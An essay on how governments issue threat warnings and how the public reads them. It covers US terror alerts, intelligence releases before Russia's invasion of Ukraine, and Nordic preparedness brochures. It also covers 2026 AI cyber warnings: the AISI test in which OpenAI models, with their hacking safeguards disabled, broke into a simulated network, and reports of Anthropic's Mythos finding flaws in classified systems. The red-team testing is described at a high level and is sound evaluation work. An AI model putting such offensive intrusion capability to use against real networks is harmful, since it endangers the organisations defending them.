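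When the threat level rose from yellow to orange, people learned that the danger had grown, but usually not where or when an attack might come, or what to do. Federal and state officials told GAO in 2004 that they needed more specific information, and some had learned of changes in the level from the news. When the government did give details, it sometimes left out important ones. In August 2004 it named financial buildings in New York, Newark and Washington as possible targets, and a day later admitted that most of the surveillance behind the warning was three or four years old.

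The alerts also had a political effect. *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (Robb Willer, 2004) compared them with opinion polls and found that President Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. This gave critics a reason to suspect that officials timed warnings for political gain. It does not prove that they did, and the public had no evidence to settle the question.

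A review panel concluded in 2009 that the US terrorism alert system had lost the public's confidence, and the Department of Homeland Security replaced it in April 2011. Alerts under the new system were to describe the threat, recommend steps and carry an expiry date. The department then issued none for more than four years. In 2015 it added a looser category, the bulletin, for general trends. Expiry dates make officials reconsider a warning but don't force them to drop it, and the department has since kept bulletins in force for years at a time by issuing a new one when the last ran out.

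### Intelligence releases before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US government published intelligence about Russian plans unusually quickly. In December 2021 officials gave reporters satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February they said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using actors and corpses. The releases did not deter Russia, which invaded three weeks later.

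The American warnings may have weakened Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine. Shortly before the invasion, Russian-backed separatists displayed a burnt car and bodies, which they blamed on a Ukrainian bomb. Bellingcat, a group that investigates public evidence, consulted a forensic pathologist, who thought that one skull showed cuts from an autopsy. Reporters who remembered the warnings had good reason to suspect such scenes. Nobody knows how many people would have believed the story otherwise, but the warnings were prebunking against a real disinformation attempt, and they had to work for only a few weeks.

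The troop estimate was more convincing than the warning about the film because outsiders could check it against satellite photographs they bought themselves. When a reporter asked for evidence of the film plot, a State Department spokesman pointed to the government's own announcement. Many people remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Even some allied officials apparently did not expect an invasion so soon, since the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began and had to leave by road.

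Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western leaders in January 2022 not to cause panic. In August, he told the Washington Post that an open warning to Ukrainians would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. He also thought people would have left and Russia would have conquered the country more easily. Critics replied that families had lost the chance to store food or move elderly relatives. Both could be right, because a warning that helps households prepare may also weaken the country if too many people leave.

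### Citizen guidance in Sweden and Finland

There appears to be no public study that compares households that received the Swedish brochure with similar households that did not, although people often cite Sweden and Finland as proof that informing citizens works. Sweden sends the brochure to every household, which leaves no group for comparison. If surveys found that people stored more water after the brochure went out in November 2024, the war in Ukraine could explain the increase just as well.

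Sweden could test fairly cheaply whether its brochure makes households better prepared. Delivery of the 2024 edition took about two weeks. Next time, the government could still send the brochure to every home, but deliver it to some randomly chosen areas three months before the rest. During those months, it could compare how many homes in each group had stored water, a radio and cash.

Finland has ranked first in every edition of the Media Literacy Index, which the Open Society Institute in Sofia publishes to estimate how well countries could resist disinformation. But the institute calculates the index from school results, press freedom, trust and similar figures, not from tests of whether people believe false stories. Finland's ranking is therefore evidence of good schools and a free press, but provides little evidence about the effect of official guidance.

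### The British network test

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

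AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Help Net Security lists further conditions from AISI's technical report. The testers gave the models one narrow goal, to recover a particular administrator's password data. They had turned off a Windows feature that protects such data because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network used none of the cloud services that most companies depend on.

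News coverage left out some of this. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was the fastest run, and the typical run took about three times as long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave only the five-hour figure. It also quoted AISI's view that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since more money or human help might have improved the results, but the danger to a real company could be lower because it may have active defenders that the simulation lacked. Because AISI had published the details, interested readers could correct the impression left by the coverage.

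The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to take familiar measures, such as working out who owns each connected system and taking offline any old systems they cannot monitor or repair. According to Engadget, the NCSC also told them to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

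A manager could do several of these things once, in an afternoon or a month, and would know when they were finished. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages are most likely to produce this kind of action. But a hospital whose IT team already has a long queue of fixes would need more staff to follow the advice to repair flaws within hours, however well its managers understand the threat. It is too early to know how many organisations acted on any of the advice.

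### The encryption warning

A day later, on 2 December, the American NSA issued two documents about the threat to encryption. In an advisory for operators of national security systems, it called AI companies' discoveries "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026). In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some years away, or limited to certain systems. The agencies did not explain how the two statements fit together, and they withheld the findings that would have helped readers work it out.

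MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the advisory's specific instructions, which include making an inventory of where systems rely on encryption and checking new equipment before buying it, since some hardware cannot be updated later. These instructions were useful to a defence contractor, who also had a deadline to meet. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that new national security purchases must use encryption designed to resist quantum computers from 1 January 2027.

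Other businesses mainly received an appeal to hurry. Dustin Moody, a cryptographer at NIST, says past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 15 years. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told The Korea Times that changing encryption this time could cost 2.5 to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. For a company that spends $2 million a year on IT, that is $50,000 to $100,000. The company can afford this, but it has to decide whether to spend the money on encryption now or on something else. Seeing the secret findings might have settled that question.

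Ordinary people had even less to do, because software companies make most of the changes for them. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, told The Korea Times that 73% of the human traffic on its network already used the newer encryption.

Readers soon began guessing at what the warning had left out. One security executive suspected that it was prompted by a rumour about AI breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The National Law Review's legal alert *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* told businesses that AI could now "circumvent existing quantum cryptography". Officials had not said that AI had broken any encryption in use. The alert seems to have confused the secret discoveries with Anthropic's published work on lattice cryptography,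 which outside experts considered far from a practical attack.

The alert still gave businesses sensible advice, telling them to find out what they encrypt, talk to their suppliers and set money aside. A reader who misunderstood the danger could still do the right thing, but could also conclude that the new encryption was broken and stop installing it. According to The Free Press Journal, Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer who reviewed Anthropic's work, warned that stopping would leave companies with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

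### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. The official hearing page, Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations, none of whom could confirm what an NSA director had told a senator in private. The page has no transcript, but PBS carried live video with an article by Huamani (2026), *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*, so the public could check what Warner said but not whether it was accurate.

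Later in June, an unnamed US official gave a milder account in an Associated Press story, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested sensitive government systems together, and that Mythos had found some flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

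The difference is important because finding a weakness in a system does not mean getting past its other defences. The public also does not know how many systems the testers examined, what access they gave the model, or whether they used working networks or copies.

By then the remark had spread without its context. The Economist quoted it, and social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said in writing that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats". A misinformation specialist told Straight Arrow that corrections like Joshi's rarely reach as many people as the original claim.

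Warner was making an argument about policy. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version, in which Warner was glad that a careful company had built the model first but said the country could not rely on voluntary testing when the next company might be less ethical. That argument deserves consideration, but voters had to take its main evidence on trust. Warner made the same complaint about the administration in August, when a letter from Senator Warner's office (2026) criticised the Commerce Department for restricting Anthropic's models over an "undisclosed national security concern" and settling the matter out of public view.

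| | Zero Energy test | Encryption warning | Warner's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public learned | Which models succeeded, how long they took, what they cost and the flaws in the test | That AI companies had found something important about encryption | That a model had done alarmingly well against secret systems |
| What outsiders could check | Much of the method | Anthropic's lattice work, but not the other discoveries | Only that Warner had said it |
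| What readers could do | Disconnect, repair and monitor systems | List and replace encryption, without knowing what was most urgent | Ask Congress for mandatory testing |
| How people misread it | The fastest run became the usual one | Some thought AI had already broken encryption | A test became a breach |

The press simplified even the most careful of the three, so detail does not prevent misreading, but it does limit the damage. Someone who believes that a break-in takes five hours when it actually takes fifteen will still take the right precautions.

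### Concern without understanding

Alarming the public further would add little, because many people are already worried. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 53% were not confident that they could tell whether a person or an AI had made something.

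That was people's own estimate of their skill. Pew had tested knowledge directly in May 2023. Only 32% of adults knew roughly how chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers, and 42% knew what a deepfake was. Many more people have used chatbots since, so the 32% figure has probably risen. The most useful result for security was that just 48% could recognise an example of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password and is one of the simplest protections against stolen passwords. A campaign that raised that figure would probably do more good than one that further alarmed the half of the country that is already worried.

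Some officials still issue warnings meant to raise concern. On 5 December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, told an audience in Doha to "buckle up for extraordinary changes ahead" and spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Metreweli asked developers to open their laboratories to testing and governments to agree on rules. The speech may have been sensible for diplomats, but a hospital manager would have learned nothing from it about what to do.

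### Which claims hold

Supporters of openness are right that most defenders will never hold a security clearance. Their claim that people who understand a threat will prepare for it holds best when the action is specific, affordable and needed only once. It is much weaker when people must stay alert every day, as with phishing. People report attacks if reporting is easy and somebody responds. Prebunking, which means warning people about misinformation before they see it, makes them a little harder to deceive for a few weeks or months, but it may also make them distrust true information.

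The claim about accountability has some support from laws that require companies to tell customers when their data has been stolen. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states, which adopted these laws at different times, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. Customers who were notified could cancel their cards, and companies had a reason to prevent breaches that they would be embarrassed to disclose. Both responses depended on specific information about a named company. By contrast, Americans could not check the terror alerts, and their approval of the president rose after them. Vague warnings may therefore increase support for defence spending without making anyone more accountable for it.

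Openness plausibly lowers mistrust abroad, but this has not been shown. Before the invasion of Ukraine, evidence that allies could check seems to have persuaded them more than assertions did, but no comparable case shows that a rival became less suspicious after reading about American or British AI capabilities.

The evidence favours disclosures like the British one, in which an agency publishes a result, the test's weaknesses and a short list of things to do. Agencies could improve on it by separating what a small organisation can do this week from what needs new staff, and by giving a date after which readers should look for a newer assessment. They could also work through trade associations and suppliers, since people in the Los Angeles experiment did more after discussing the advice.

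It is harder to help the public prepare when the findings are secret. In the encryption case, officials could have told hospitals to protect stored medical records before login pages, without explaining why. Even that instruction could have helped an adversary guess what the companies had found. Officials would have had to weigh that risk against the risk of saying nothing, since attackers could copy records while hospitals were still working on the wrong systems.
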